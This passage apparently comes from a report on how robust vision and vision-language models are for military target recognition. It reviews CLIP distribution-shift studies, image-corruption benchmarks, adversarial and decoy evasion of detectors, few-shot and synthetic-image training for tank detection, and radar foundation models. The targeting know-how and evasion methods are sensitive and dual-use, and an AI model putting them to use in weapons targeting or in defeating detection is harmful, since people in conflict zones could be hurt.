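Researchers agree that CLIP did better on the altered sets but disagree about why. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the wording of prompts at test time, and the contrastive method, which trains a model to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP.

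Next they used about 15 million photographs from Flickr, a more varied set. One model learned from the images alone, and the team added class names only at the end, by searching the captions for them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a model with full CLIP training, and was about as robust. Over a hundred experiments with prompts produced no real gain, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet. Earlier work had shown that adding images doesn't help if the mix stays the same. That left the variety of the images as the main cause of robustness. Captions help only indirectly, because they let engineers use varied images that nobody has labeled.

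However, varied training data might help either by teaching a model features that hold up in new conditions or by already including the test conditions. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many drawings, so drawings in a test would be new to a model trained on ImageNet but not to CLIP.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2023 by removing images and retraining. They began with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the closest ImageNet photograph by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produced for the images. They then removed every web image that was closer to the drawing than that photograph was, which left the web collection no more similar to the test than ImageNet was. This removed only 8.3 million images, and accuracy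 on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The closest matches therefore explain part of CLIP's success, but the retrained model still scored about 30 percentage points higher than a standard model would.

This experiment left many drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed very similar sketches but kept sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in a second experiment, reported in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labeled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or unclear, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They then trained one copy of CLIP on only the 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs and, for comparison, another on 57 million random images from the same web collection.

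| What the researchers removed | Test | Accuracy with those images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million images closest to the test drawings | ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| 5.7 million images closest to the test renditions | ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Everything not clearly a photograph | Seven sets of drawings, paintings and other renditions | 39.6% | 17.8% |
| Everything not clearly a photograph | Five sets of photographs | 37.0% | 39.7% |

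Removing renditions from the training data cut the model's accuracy on renditions by more than half. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions, that accuracy rose to 40.8%. The size of the loss hardly changed as they varied the training set from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone probably wouldn't have fixed it. The model trained only on photographs was as robust as before on altered sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles.

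The two experiments are consistent if CLIP needs training on the kind of image but not on the particular image. A model trained on drawings of many things may recognize a drawn dog even if its training data had no similar drawing of a dog, while a model trained only on photographs usually can't. CLIP's robustness to new photographs may also come partly from training on similar ones, because nobody removed photographs with odd angles or backgrounds from the training data.

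*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) goes further and argues that zero-shot CLIP has no effective robustness. The usual calculation treats ImageNet as the ordinary data for every model, although CLIP learned from other data. If the prediction β uses accuracy on several ordinary test sets instead of one, CLIP's advantage disappears. CLIP still gets just as many drawings right, but its accuracy on them is no higher than one would expect from its accuracy on the kinds of data it learned from.

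### Sights that are rare on the web

Which explanation is right matters for thermal video, radar images and new equipment that an enemy keeps away from cameras. Pretraining may give the worst coverage of the things an army most wants to recognize. The question matters little to someone who needs a model only for things that the web covers well, such as old Soviet tanks.

OpenAI reported an early example of the problem in CLIP, which had learned to read text in images but recognized only 88% of the digits in a standard set of handwritten numerals. People recognize 99.75%, so CLIP made 48 times as many mistakes on one of the easiest recognition tasks in the field. OpenAI attributed this to pretraining data that did not cover such images. CLIP also did worse than specialized models at distinguishing aircraft variants and car models, which is much closer to what a targeting system has to do.

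Models are less accurate on rare kinds of images, but they still classify some correctly. In the 2023 experiments, CLIP classified about 35% of the test sketches correctly when the web collection contained nothing much like them, and up to 69% when it contained near-duplicates. The 2024 experiments are more encouraging about data scarcity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs, and found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Pretraining on a common kind of image thus reduced the number of examples needed of a less common kind.

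If that held for military sensors, an army could start with a model trained on ordinary photographs and train it further on a small collection of its own images. The comparison is at least plausible for thermal images, which keep the outlines of objects, as drawings do. Radar images differ from photographs far more than drawings do. Also, "far fewer" in these experiments still meant a great many web images, not a few dozen. Tests on military vehicles are better evidence of how many images an army would need.

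Cummings's brittleness objection, that models can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, fits ImageNet models well and CLIP much less well. But a skeptic can reply that training on web data only widened the set of assumptions. The retraining experiments mostly support that reply for changes in image style, but don't settle whether it holds for changes between photographs, such as in angle and background.

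### Weather, blur and damaged images

CLIP's advantage does not extend to artificially corrupted images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP models no more robust than corresponding standard narrow models on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated weather and compression.

The way these models represent images may be part of the reason. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that as images become more damaged, the lists of numbers a CLIP network produces for them become more alike, both within a class and between classes. This makes it harder for a small classifier on top of the network to tell the classes apart. Ramos and colleagues found that the lists also contain traces of how a camera took an image and how software processed it, and that these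 traces can outweigh what the image shows. A change of sensor could therefore plausibly cause a model to make errors even when the object is familiar. In tests of 84 CLIP models, Tu and colleagues found that the design of the network strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

Most mild image damage has little effect on newer vision-language models, but they have a few severe weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models with 4 billion to 30 billion weights. The models answered the same multiple-choice questions about images damaged in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths, which made 133 settings in all. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, between 64% and 90% of the mild settings, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

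The settings that lowered scores most were often different from those that look worst to a person. Severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3 points, more than fog, frost, snow, rain or spatter did on average, even at full strength. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from warping the image or from resampling it, as software does when it changes an image's size. In a military system, video may pass through several such steps between the camera and the model, so a routine software change could reduce performance more than heavy snow does.

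Raw accuracy understates these failures because a model can answer some questions without the images. One of the models, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with intact images and 40.0% with no images, a gain of 48.4 points from the images. In its worst setting, its accuracy fell by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain.

Some of the other losses may overstate the models' errors. The researchers kept the questions and answers fixed, but inverting an image's colors changes the correct answer to a question about color, and mirroring it swaps left and right. Part of the 10.1-point loss from inverted colors may therefore come from models describing the altered images correctly.

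Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend on the number of weights. The smallest and largest Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. But this comparison is weaker than it looks because the largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time. That model also made the fewest errors of any model on the damaged MMBench images, because it started from a higher accuracy. Model family made a clearer difference. Strong sensor noise of the kind low light produces lowered the Gemma model's accuracy by 12.9 points and that of the Qwen models by about 5.

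These results count against the idea that foundation models are no longer brittle, but they are little evidence of whether narrow models would have done better, because the benchmark includes none. The models tested are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which makes them more relevant to a computer aboard a drone than to one in a headquarters. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so it doesn't address the false confidence that worried Simpson most. The uneven pattern is still useful to testers, because it suggests that a model that passes a test at full strength may fail a milder one. Glass blur sometimes reduced accuracy more when it was mild than when it was strong.

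Some losses are beyond any model's power to repair. Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, represents cloudy water with a standard formula that also describes haze in air:

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

The effect of haze on an image can be written as I = Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the brightness of an object in clear conditions, t is the share of its light that gets through, A is the brightness of the surrounding haze, and I is the brightness that reaches the camera. Suppose a vehicle has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the ground behind it has 100, the haze has 200, and only 2% of the light gets through. The brightness reaching the camera is then 198.4 for the vehicle and 198.0 for the ground. A camera that records whole numbers stores 198 for both, so the vehicle can't be distinguished from the ground in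 the image. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, gives the general rule that no computation on an image can add to the information it contains about the scene.

A large model can still guess from context, such as that a shape on a road is probably a truck. These guesses are often right, but they reflect what is usual in such places, and an operator may not be able to tell them from observations. Adding another source of information is the better remedy. Alam used about 4,000 pairs of camera and sonar images from a test pool, and gave the camera images to a frozen copy of DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. When he degraded the camera images as far as the experiment allowed, the model averaged 46% accuracy across object types. Adding sonar, which the cloudy water did not affect, raised this to 62%.

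The combination worked because its training included degraded images, which taught it to rely more on sonar as the camera failed. The weight it gave to sonar rose from 14% in clear water to 41% in the worst conditions. These are preliminary results from a single pool, and the system was given each object's location in advance, which made the task much easier than having to find the objects. The results still support the inexpensive precaution of including bad conditions when training the part of a system that combines its sensors.

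### Shifts that an enemy causes on purpose

An average over many conditions is a poor guide when an enemy can choose among them. The largest model in *VLM-RobustBench* lost an average of about 1.7 points across all 133 settings on MMBench, but 29.4 points in its worst setting. An enemy controls its own vehicles, clothing and movements, though not how the other side resizes its video.

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, describes the best-known military example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a robot's detection software on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself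 as a fir tree.

The test that Plummer cites therefore pitted a narrow model, trained on a few days of examples of people walking, against people who had good reason not to walk normally. It is only an anecdote, since it involved eight Marines and one robot and there are no figures for how the software performed otherwise, but it shows how little effort it can take to do something a model has not learned to recognize.

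A vision-language model might do better, but having seen more boxes would not be enough. If it recognized the box but its instructions were to report people, it would still report nothing. Somebody would have to tell it to report any approaching object, or it would have to infer that someone was moving the box across the traffic circle. The robot's camera could at least record the box moving, so the evidence was available. Good decoys are harder to detect because they remove that evidence too. A foundation model's broad knowledge may help it notice a crude decoy, but the other side can test its decoys on the same publicly available models before using them. How well models perform against decoys tested this way has to be judged from the record of current wars.

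Researchers have studied adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to make a model fail, much more than simple disguises such as cardboard boxes. The alterations are sometimes too slight for a person to notice. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, treat resistance to adversarial inputs as a separate requirement from resistance to noise or natural shifts, and distinguish attackers by how much they know about the model. They describe experiments in which images designed against public CLIP models also misled other large vision-language models at a high rate, so keeping a model secret may not protect it. Foundation models may make this weakness worse. If an army fine-tunes a public model, an enemy can study the original, and many systems that appear unrelated may share its faults.

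Howe and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), tested language models of many sizes on classification tasks and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless they had safety training. Training on adversarial examples helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit. Attacks also grew steadily more effective with more computing power, and in every model tested, the same increase in computing improved the attack more than the defense. The team thought that adversarial training might eventually reverse this in very large models.

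Image models show a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Their best model correctly classified about 74% of pictures that had been altered to fool it. They projected that more data and computing would raise this slowly toward a ceiling of about 90%. People also level off near 90% on such pictures, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows. Perfect resistance is therefore the wrong standard, but the gap between 74% and 90% on a simple task suggests that improving robustness through scale takes a lot of data and computing.

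Training a model against adversarial inputs can also reduce its accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models trained this way on video, counting each model's worst answer among nearly identical frames. The models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points, meaning they scored that much higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the versions without it.

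Most of these experiments let the attacker alter the digital input directly, which an enemy in the field can rarely do. An enemy usually has to change what the sensor detects, from a distance and in whatever light there is, and subtle alterations may not work under those conditions. Laboratory success rates therefore probably overstate the danger from attacks of this kind. The experiments also leave out cruder methods, like those the Marines were free to use, because a benchmark limits in advance what the attacker may change.

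## Recognizing military vehicles from few or synthetic images

Tests on drawings and payphones give only indirect evidence of how many labeled pictures of a vehicle an army needs. TNO, a Dutch research institute with a large defense division, published a direct test in April 2026. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 8 or 24 real photographs of each of 15 military vehicles, then tried to make up for the shortage with synthetic images.

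### Eight photographs of each vehicle

The 15 classes include tanks such as the Leopard and the T-90, howitzers, scout cars, armored personnel carriers and two makes of military truck. The team had 959 photographs of these vehicles from the web and kept 449 for the final test, between 21 and 50 of each vehicle. Their detector, RF-DETR, was pretrained, so they only had to fine-tune it. Its first part is DINOv2, the image model from Alam's sonar experiment, and its second part had learned to locate everyday objects.

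A detector has to draw a box around each vehicle as well as name it, and the team scored both tasks together with a measure called mAP50, for mean average precision at 50% overlap. A detection counts as correct if the name is right and the box fits well enough:

(area inside both boxes) ÷ (area inside at least one of them) ≥ 0.5

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the ratio is 0.67 and the detection counts. If the box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 0.43 and the detection doesn't count.

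The next step is to rank each class's detections by confidence. The precision at each correct detection is the share of detections up to that point in the ranking that were correct. The class's average precision is the mean of these values, with a zero included for each vehicle the detector missed. If a test has two Leopards and the ranked detections are right, wrong, right, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. mAP50 is the mean of the average precisions over all 15 classes, times 100.

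An mAP50 of 83 therefore doesn't mean that 83% of the detector's answers were right. The score also uses confidence only to rank those answers. Halving every confidence value would leave the score unchanged, so a high mAP50 is no evidence that a detector avoids the false confidence seen in Simpson's missile test.

The detector scored 62.9 with 8 real photographs per class and 83.1 with 24. Adding synthetic images raised both scores. Each number below is a mean over three training runs.

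| Images used to fine-tune the detector | 8 real photographs per class | 24 real photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Rendered 3D models only (no real photographs) | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Generated images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
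| Real, rendered and generated from outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The best mix of synthetic images and 8 photographs per class scored almost exactly the same as 24 photographs per class alone. In this test, the synthetic images replaced 16 real photographs per class, or 240 in all.

The team also used 150 more real photographs, ten per class, to choose which version of the detector to keep during training. An army with only eight pictures of a vehicle would have to hold some of them back from training or choose another way.

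### Making more pictures from the same photographs

The team rendered the images in Blender, a 3D graphics program, by placing detailed models of the vehicles in varied surroundings and changing the angle, distance and surface texture. It used 150 pictures of each vehicle. This method requires a good 3D model, which an army may not have for an enemy's newest equipment.

The generated images needed no 3D model. They came from FLUX.1, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image that matches a text description is left. FLUX can draw a generic armored scout car, but it can't reliably draw a Fennek, the scout car that the Dutch and German armies use. The team taught it each vehicle from the same 8 or 24 photographs that trained the detector:

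1. A vision-language model, Gemma 3, wrote a two-sentence caption for each photograph, covering the vehicle, the camera angle, the light and the surroundings.
2. The team trained a separate LoRA correction for each vehicle on its captioned photographs and left FLUX's own weights frozen. Training ran for 2,000 steps of one image each, so with 8 photographs FLUX went over each one about 250 times.
3. GPT-4 wrote new captions that placed the vehicle in other scenes.
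4. The adapted generator drew 150 new images of each vehicle from these captions.
5. GroundingDINO, a pretrained detector that finds whatever a phrase describes, drew a box around the "military vehicle" in each image. The name of the vehicle was already known, because each adapted generator drew only one type.

The procedure used five pretrained models, counting DINOv2 inside the detector, and no one labeled any of these images by hand. Earlier training on data that had little to do with war thus replaced most of the labeling that Stefanick expected each new problem to require.

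FLUX often did not produce the requested camera angle, and most of its images showed vehicles from the front or slightly to one side. A prompt for a Boxer, a German-Dutch armored vehicle, partly hidden behind boulders also produced a Boxer in plain view. The team made a second set of images with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator follow a given outline. Software traced the edges of a rendered vehicle, and FLUX filled in the surface, the light and the background. With 8 real photographs, replacing the first set of generated images with the second raised the score from 70.9 to 76.0. With 24 photographs, the gain was 2.3 points, not much more than the variation between training runs.

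The outlines came from the 3D models, so the best scores in the table also depend on having a 3D model of the vehicle. For a vehicle known only from eight photographs, the relevant score is 70.9 rather than 82.7. That is still 8 points higher than the score from using the photographs alone.

### Why synthetic images did badly alone and well in a mixture

The rendered images were by far the worst training set on their own, but they supplemented real photographs better than the first set of generated images did. Adding them to 8 real photographs raised the score by 14.9 points, compared with 8.0 for the generated images. An image's value as a supplement evidently depends on something other than its resemblance to a photograph.

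*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from TNO and the Swedish defense research agency FOI, treats the synthetic-to-real gap as a kind of distribution shift. Synthetic and real images differ in lighting, sensor effects, clutter and object shape, and synthetic images tend to have less fine texture. A detector can also learn a shortcut. If rendered vehicles always have slightly sharper edges than their backgrounds, for instance, the detector can learn to look for sharp edges, which works in training but fails on real photographs.

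A few real photographs may be enough to break such shortcuts. The review cites Ljungqvist and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images have similar early layers, which pick out edges and textures, and differ mainly in the later layers, which combine simple features into whole objects. A few real photographs might therefore be enough to correct how a detector combines features it already has, since this takes far less data than learning the features. Hofmeijer and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, but still list why a little real data has such a large effect as an open question.

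They also report that in several studies, varying the synthetic images helped more than making them realistic. That fits the TNO results. The renderings showed each vehicle from many angles, whereas the first set of generated images mostly repeated the front views that FLUX tends to produce. A generator also has little information about parts of a vehicle that its photographs don't show. If none of the eight pictures includes the back of a howitzer, FLUX has to fill it in from other vehicles in its pretraining data and may get the shape wrong. An accurate 3D model includes the real shape.

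### How far this answers the data-scarcity objection

Whitty wrote of thousands or millions of labeled pictures, but the TNO detector reached a score of 83.1 with 360 training photographs across 15 classes, several of which are hard to tell apart. The data-scarcity objection is therefore much weaker now for ordinary photographs of known vehicles. The benefit of synthetic images fell from 19.8 points with 8 real photographs per class to 6.2 with 24. Fokkinga and colleagues couldn't tell whether the detector was approaching the best possible score or had only reached the limit of what this kind of synthetic image could add.

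The test was also easier than wartime use, since most of the photographs were close-ups. A stricter score, which averages the results for overlaps from 50% to 95%, was only 2.4 to 6.6 points lower than mAP50. So the detector placed its boxes accurately, and most of the improvement came from telling vehicles apart. Drone operators, by contrast, often have to decide whether a few dozen pixels show a vehicle at all.

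Training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the experiment provides little evidence about brittleness. It may also have understated the outline method's value. Fokkinga and colleagues suspect that FLUX's tendency to generate close front views happened to match the test photographs, while the outline method's more varied angles did not. Test photographs taken from above might have reversed that result.

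The test set also contains only the 15 vehicles the detector was looking for, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would mistake a civilian truck or a rock for a howitzer. Such mistakes matter most when targets are rare. With about 30 test images of a vehicle, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to certify the detector for any single vehicle.

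The experiment shows that few labels are enough for a foundation model. It doesn't measure how much worse a narrow model would have done with the same photographs, because every version of the detector was pretrained.

### Ten examples of a rare object

A civilian benchmark, *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that comparison. It contains 100 image collections with 564 object classes that are uncommon in web pretraining data. The collections include X-rays, thermal and aerial images, factory defects, and volleyball players setting or blocking. The volleyball classes resemble a military problem because the label depends on what someone is doing as well as how they look. The main test allows ten labeled examples per class. Scores are averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, which is stricter than mAP50 and gives lower numbers.

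With no examples, GroundingDINO scored 15.7, compared with 49.2 on an older benchmark of more familiar objects. It scored only 2.1 on the medical images. Fine-tuning on ten examples per class raised its overall score to 33.3. YOLO detectors, which are smaller and the closest in the benchmark to narrow models, scored between 20.1 and 23.4 with the same ten examples. The difference was larger on aerial images, where GroundingDINO scored 31.8 and the best YOLO detector scored 18.2.

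YOLO detectors trained on all the labels scored about 55 to 56. The full collections average roughly 2,400 labeled objects per class, including those in the test images. In 2025, therefore, a foundation model given ten examples scored well below a narrow model trained on plenty of data.

The gap has since narrowed. In late 2025, *SAM 3* presented a large model that finds every instance of a concept in an image. It needed fine-tuning for the benchmark's specialized classes and scored 35.7 with ten examples. Yu, Sha and colleagues then reached 41.9 in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026), about three quarters of the YOLO score with full labels. They took an open version of GroundingDINO, ran some of its final layers in parallel instead of in sequence, and averaged the outputs. They also report fewer overconfident detections on images from unfamiliar collections,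 the fault that mAP doesn't measure.

Their results on a second benchmark, a set of satellite and aerial images called DIOR, show how quickly the first few labels improve detection. A related pretrained detector scored 5.3 with no examples. Their method scored 24.6 with one example per class, 35.3 with five and 41.5 with ten, so the first example raised the score more than the next nine combined. An army that can't get a thousand pictures of a new launcher might still detect it much better with one or two.

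Results on thermal images are more mixed. *From Words to Wavelengths* (2025) describes two pretrained vision-language detectors adapted to pairs of color and thermal images. With five examples, they scored 70.7 and 69.9 mAP50 on FLIR, a set of road scenes, while two detectors designed for such pairs scored 40.6 and 27.8. This is close to the comparison skeptics should want, and the pretrained models did much better. With thermal images alone, one pretrained detector scored 69.7 on FLIR, almost as high as with both kinds together. But on a second, more varied set, the other scored only 40.0 with thermal images alone and 66.0 with color alone. Pretraining on color photographs can carry over to thermal cameras, but not dependably. Both sets also show everyday scenes rather than camouflaged armor.

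Fine-tuning takes time and some expertise, and the companies that sell the leading models often don't let customers do it. The alternative is to put the examples in the prompt, but the results so far are disappointing. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 of the benchmark's collections. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 when given only the class names, and 23.9 when also given written instructions and example images. Adding example images to the instructions lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, from 11.4 to 7.0.

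The team improved the results by turning the examples into written descriptions. Their program prompts a model to describe each class, tests the description on the ten examples, and gives the model the worst false alarms and misses. The model then repeatedly revises the description to exclude the false alarms and include the misses, with a new test after each revision. Revising the prompt this way raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 26.4. The winner of a 2025 competition on the same 20 collections, which allowed any method of training, had scored 50.1, nearly twice as high.

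### Recognition with no training images

In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave general-purpose models no labeled examples of military vehicles. They separated the task of locating objects from that of naming them because large vision-language models were good at naming objects but bad at locating them.

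In the first stage, a detector called YOLO-World searched the image for anything matching the word "vehicle". It often failed to name an unfamiliar vehicle but could still draw a box around it. In the second stage, the program cut out each box and sent it to a vision-language model, which named what was in it. The best results usually came from giving the model a list of possible names, plus the option "novel", and asking it to describe the vehicle's features before choosing. In one thermal image, this step corrected the model's answer from "tank" to "armored personnel carrier".

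The military test used 2,595 images of eight classes of vehicle at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 meters. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not trained on any of the images, was right 73.6% of the time at 1,000 meters and 73.5% at 2,000. Between 3,000 and 5,000 meters, its accuracy fell to 36.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.7%, 70.4% and 32.8% at the same distances.

Much of this drop may be due to optics, since through the same lens a vehicle at 4,000 meters covers a sixteenth of the pixels it covers at 1,000. The experiment didn't include a narrow model trained on distant vehicles, so it doesn't show whether one would have been more accurate at those distances. Whatever the cause, the practical problem for an army is that a system that named vehicles well at two kilometers was wrong most of the time at three or more.

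The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. The original CLIP, which the team used as a baseline, scored 1.4% at long range, while picking at random from eight names and "novel" would give about 11%, so the way the team posed the question probably lowered some scores. When the models had no list to choose from, the scoring was too lenient. The team counted whichever word a model used most often for each type of vehicle as correct, so a model that consistently gave a vehicle the wrong name could still score well.

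The team also added artificial rain to a separate set of 200 simulated desert scenes. The rain lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score from 73.3% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. In one badly degraded image, the best model called a tank a boat, saying it had a curved hull and was surrounded by water. A narrow detector would at most have given the wrong label with a high score, but a vision-language model can add a plausible argument for its mistake, which might make a hurried operator more likely to believe it.

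These models date from 2024, and their successors are much better at locating objects. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7 mAP50 on Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark*, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.1. Both were given only the class names and drew the boxes themselves, so Ranasinghe's first stage may no longer be necessary. However, the benchmark's sample images show things like basketball players, pills, bottle caps and banana trees. Its scores also aren't comparable with those on Roboflow100-VL, which uses other images and a stricter measure. The new scores make it likely that 2026 models would beat GPT-4o at 1,000 meters, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would do at 4,000 meters.

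Getting those two results also took about 14 and 24 seconds per image. Ranasinghe and colleagues had found large models too slow for real-time use and suggested using them to train smaller ones. For example, a large model could label new footage at headquarters, and a small detector could learn from those labels and run on the drone. That would help with data scarcity, but the small detector would also learn the large model's mistakes.

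### Using synthetic images to find failures

Synthetic images can also be used to test a model. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that a simulation can change one condition, such as fog or camera angle, and keep everything else the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from that change. For example, a few hundred renderings of the same missile from different heights could have shown how much of the failure in Simpson's test came from the angle. Simulation can also produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to photograph.

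Testing detectors on synthetic images gets less attention than training them on such images, and it has a similar weakness. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends in real ones, but a simulation can only reveal failures whose causes its designers included. A detector that copes with simulated netting may still fail on real netting. Synthetic tests are therefore better for finding a detector's failures than for proving that it works. One sensible use would be to run thousands of simulated cases first, then use the few real test images to check the conditions in which the detector did poorly.

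In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in real footage. They cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three publicly available videos from Ukraine and had a newer CLIP model classify them with no further training. It correctly classified 81% of the vehicles in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. The team attributes the differences to video quality. In some respects the task was easier than in the photograph experiment, because the vehicles were already boxed and the labels were broad ones such as "military truck". The videos may also have been in the model's pretraining data. Even so, accuracy varied by a factor of almost two between videos from the same war, and an average over all three would have hidden that variation.

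To find out what such errors have in common, the team turned each image into a list of numbers with the same CLIP network. They then subtracted the average for that type of vehicle from each list, leaving numbers that mostly described the surroundings. A program grouped similar images, and GPT-5 mini described what each group shared. A tester could learn from these descriptions that a classifier fails on vehicles in snow, for example, without sorting through hundreds of pictures.

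The method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs, where it picked out snow, blur and other damage that the team had deliberately added. On military vehicles it grouped images by their surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped too much to be reliable. Alblas and colleagues had expected trouble because military images are scarce in the pretraining data and have less varied backgrounds. Scarce data is thus a problem for this method as well as for the classifiers it is meant to check. The team concludes that the method could speed up a human tester's work but can't yet replace it.

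## Radar images, where pretraining data are scarce

The TNO detector could learn to recognize a howitzer from eight photographs because it had already trained on huge numbers of other photographs. Training on photographs helps much less with synthetic aperture radar, which forms images differently.

A radar on a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into an image in which the spots that reflect more strongly are brighter. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points, mostly where metal surfaces meet at an angle, and turning the vehicle can make different points light up. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that change the pattern, including the radar's frequency, the ground under the vehicle, the turret's position, and removable parts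 such as fuel tanks.

Radar images also have a grain called speckle. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, which reinforce or cancel each other almost at random. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a radar foundation model of the same name, describes speckle as x = s × n, where s is the true brightness, n is a random factor that averages 1, and x is the brightness in the image. If the radar averages L independent looks at the same spot, the typical variation is about 1/√L of the true brightness, or 25% for 16 looks and 100% for one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, conclude that methods developed for photographs don't always work on radar images without adaptation.

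Radar images are also rare on the web. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, writes that the datasets used to train the leading image models contain few radar images, if any. SARATR-X-v2 was pretrained on about 320,000 radar images from 17 public datasets, several of which show only ships. DINOv3, an image model from Meta, was trained on about 1.7 billion web images, more than 5,000 times as many.

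### Sixteen models on ten radar tasks

Inkawhich, of the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, compared 16 models as frozen feature extractors: nine trained only on photographs, three earlier radar models, and four copies of DINOv2 that Inkawhich had trained further on unlabeled radar images.

Three of the ten test tasks involve military vehicles. Two use MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank. The radar's elevation angle differs between training and test images by 2 degrees in one task and 13 degrees in the other. The third task uses SAMPLE, which pairs measured radar images with simulated ones. Models train on the simulated images and must then recognize vehicles in the measured ones.

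The other seven tasks come from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. Two of them keep conditions the same between training and test, and one of these two adds the ten MSTAR types. The other five each change one condition: the background, the radar's downward angle, the side of the vehicle facing the radar, the frequency band, or the polarization (the orientation of the radar waves).

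Each model turned every image into a list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbor classifier gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar list. The classifier needs no further training, so the score mostly reflects the quality of the model's representation. The best photograph-trained model, a DINOv3 with 6.7 billion weights, averaged 34.4% across the ten tasks, while the best radar-trained copies of DINOv2, with only 86 million weights, averaged 79.6%.

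The original DINOv2 of that size averaged 29.5%. Further training on about 110,000 unlabeled radar images, none from the three test collections, raised its average to 61.6%. Adding 68,000 unlabeled images from ATRNet-STAR raised it to 79.6%.

Training on satellite photographs did not make up for the lack of radar data. A DINOv3 model trained on about 500 million of them averaged 25.6%, while one of the same size trained on web images averaged 30.8%. Inkawhich suspects that models learn about scenes rather than objects from satellite photographs. Model size mattered much less than the type of data, since an older radar model with just 11 million weights averaged 60.3%.

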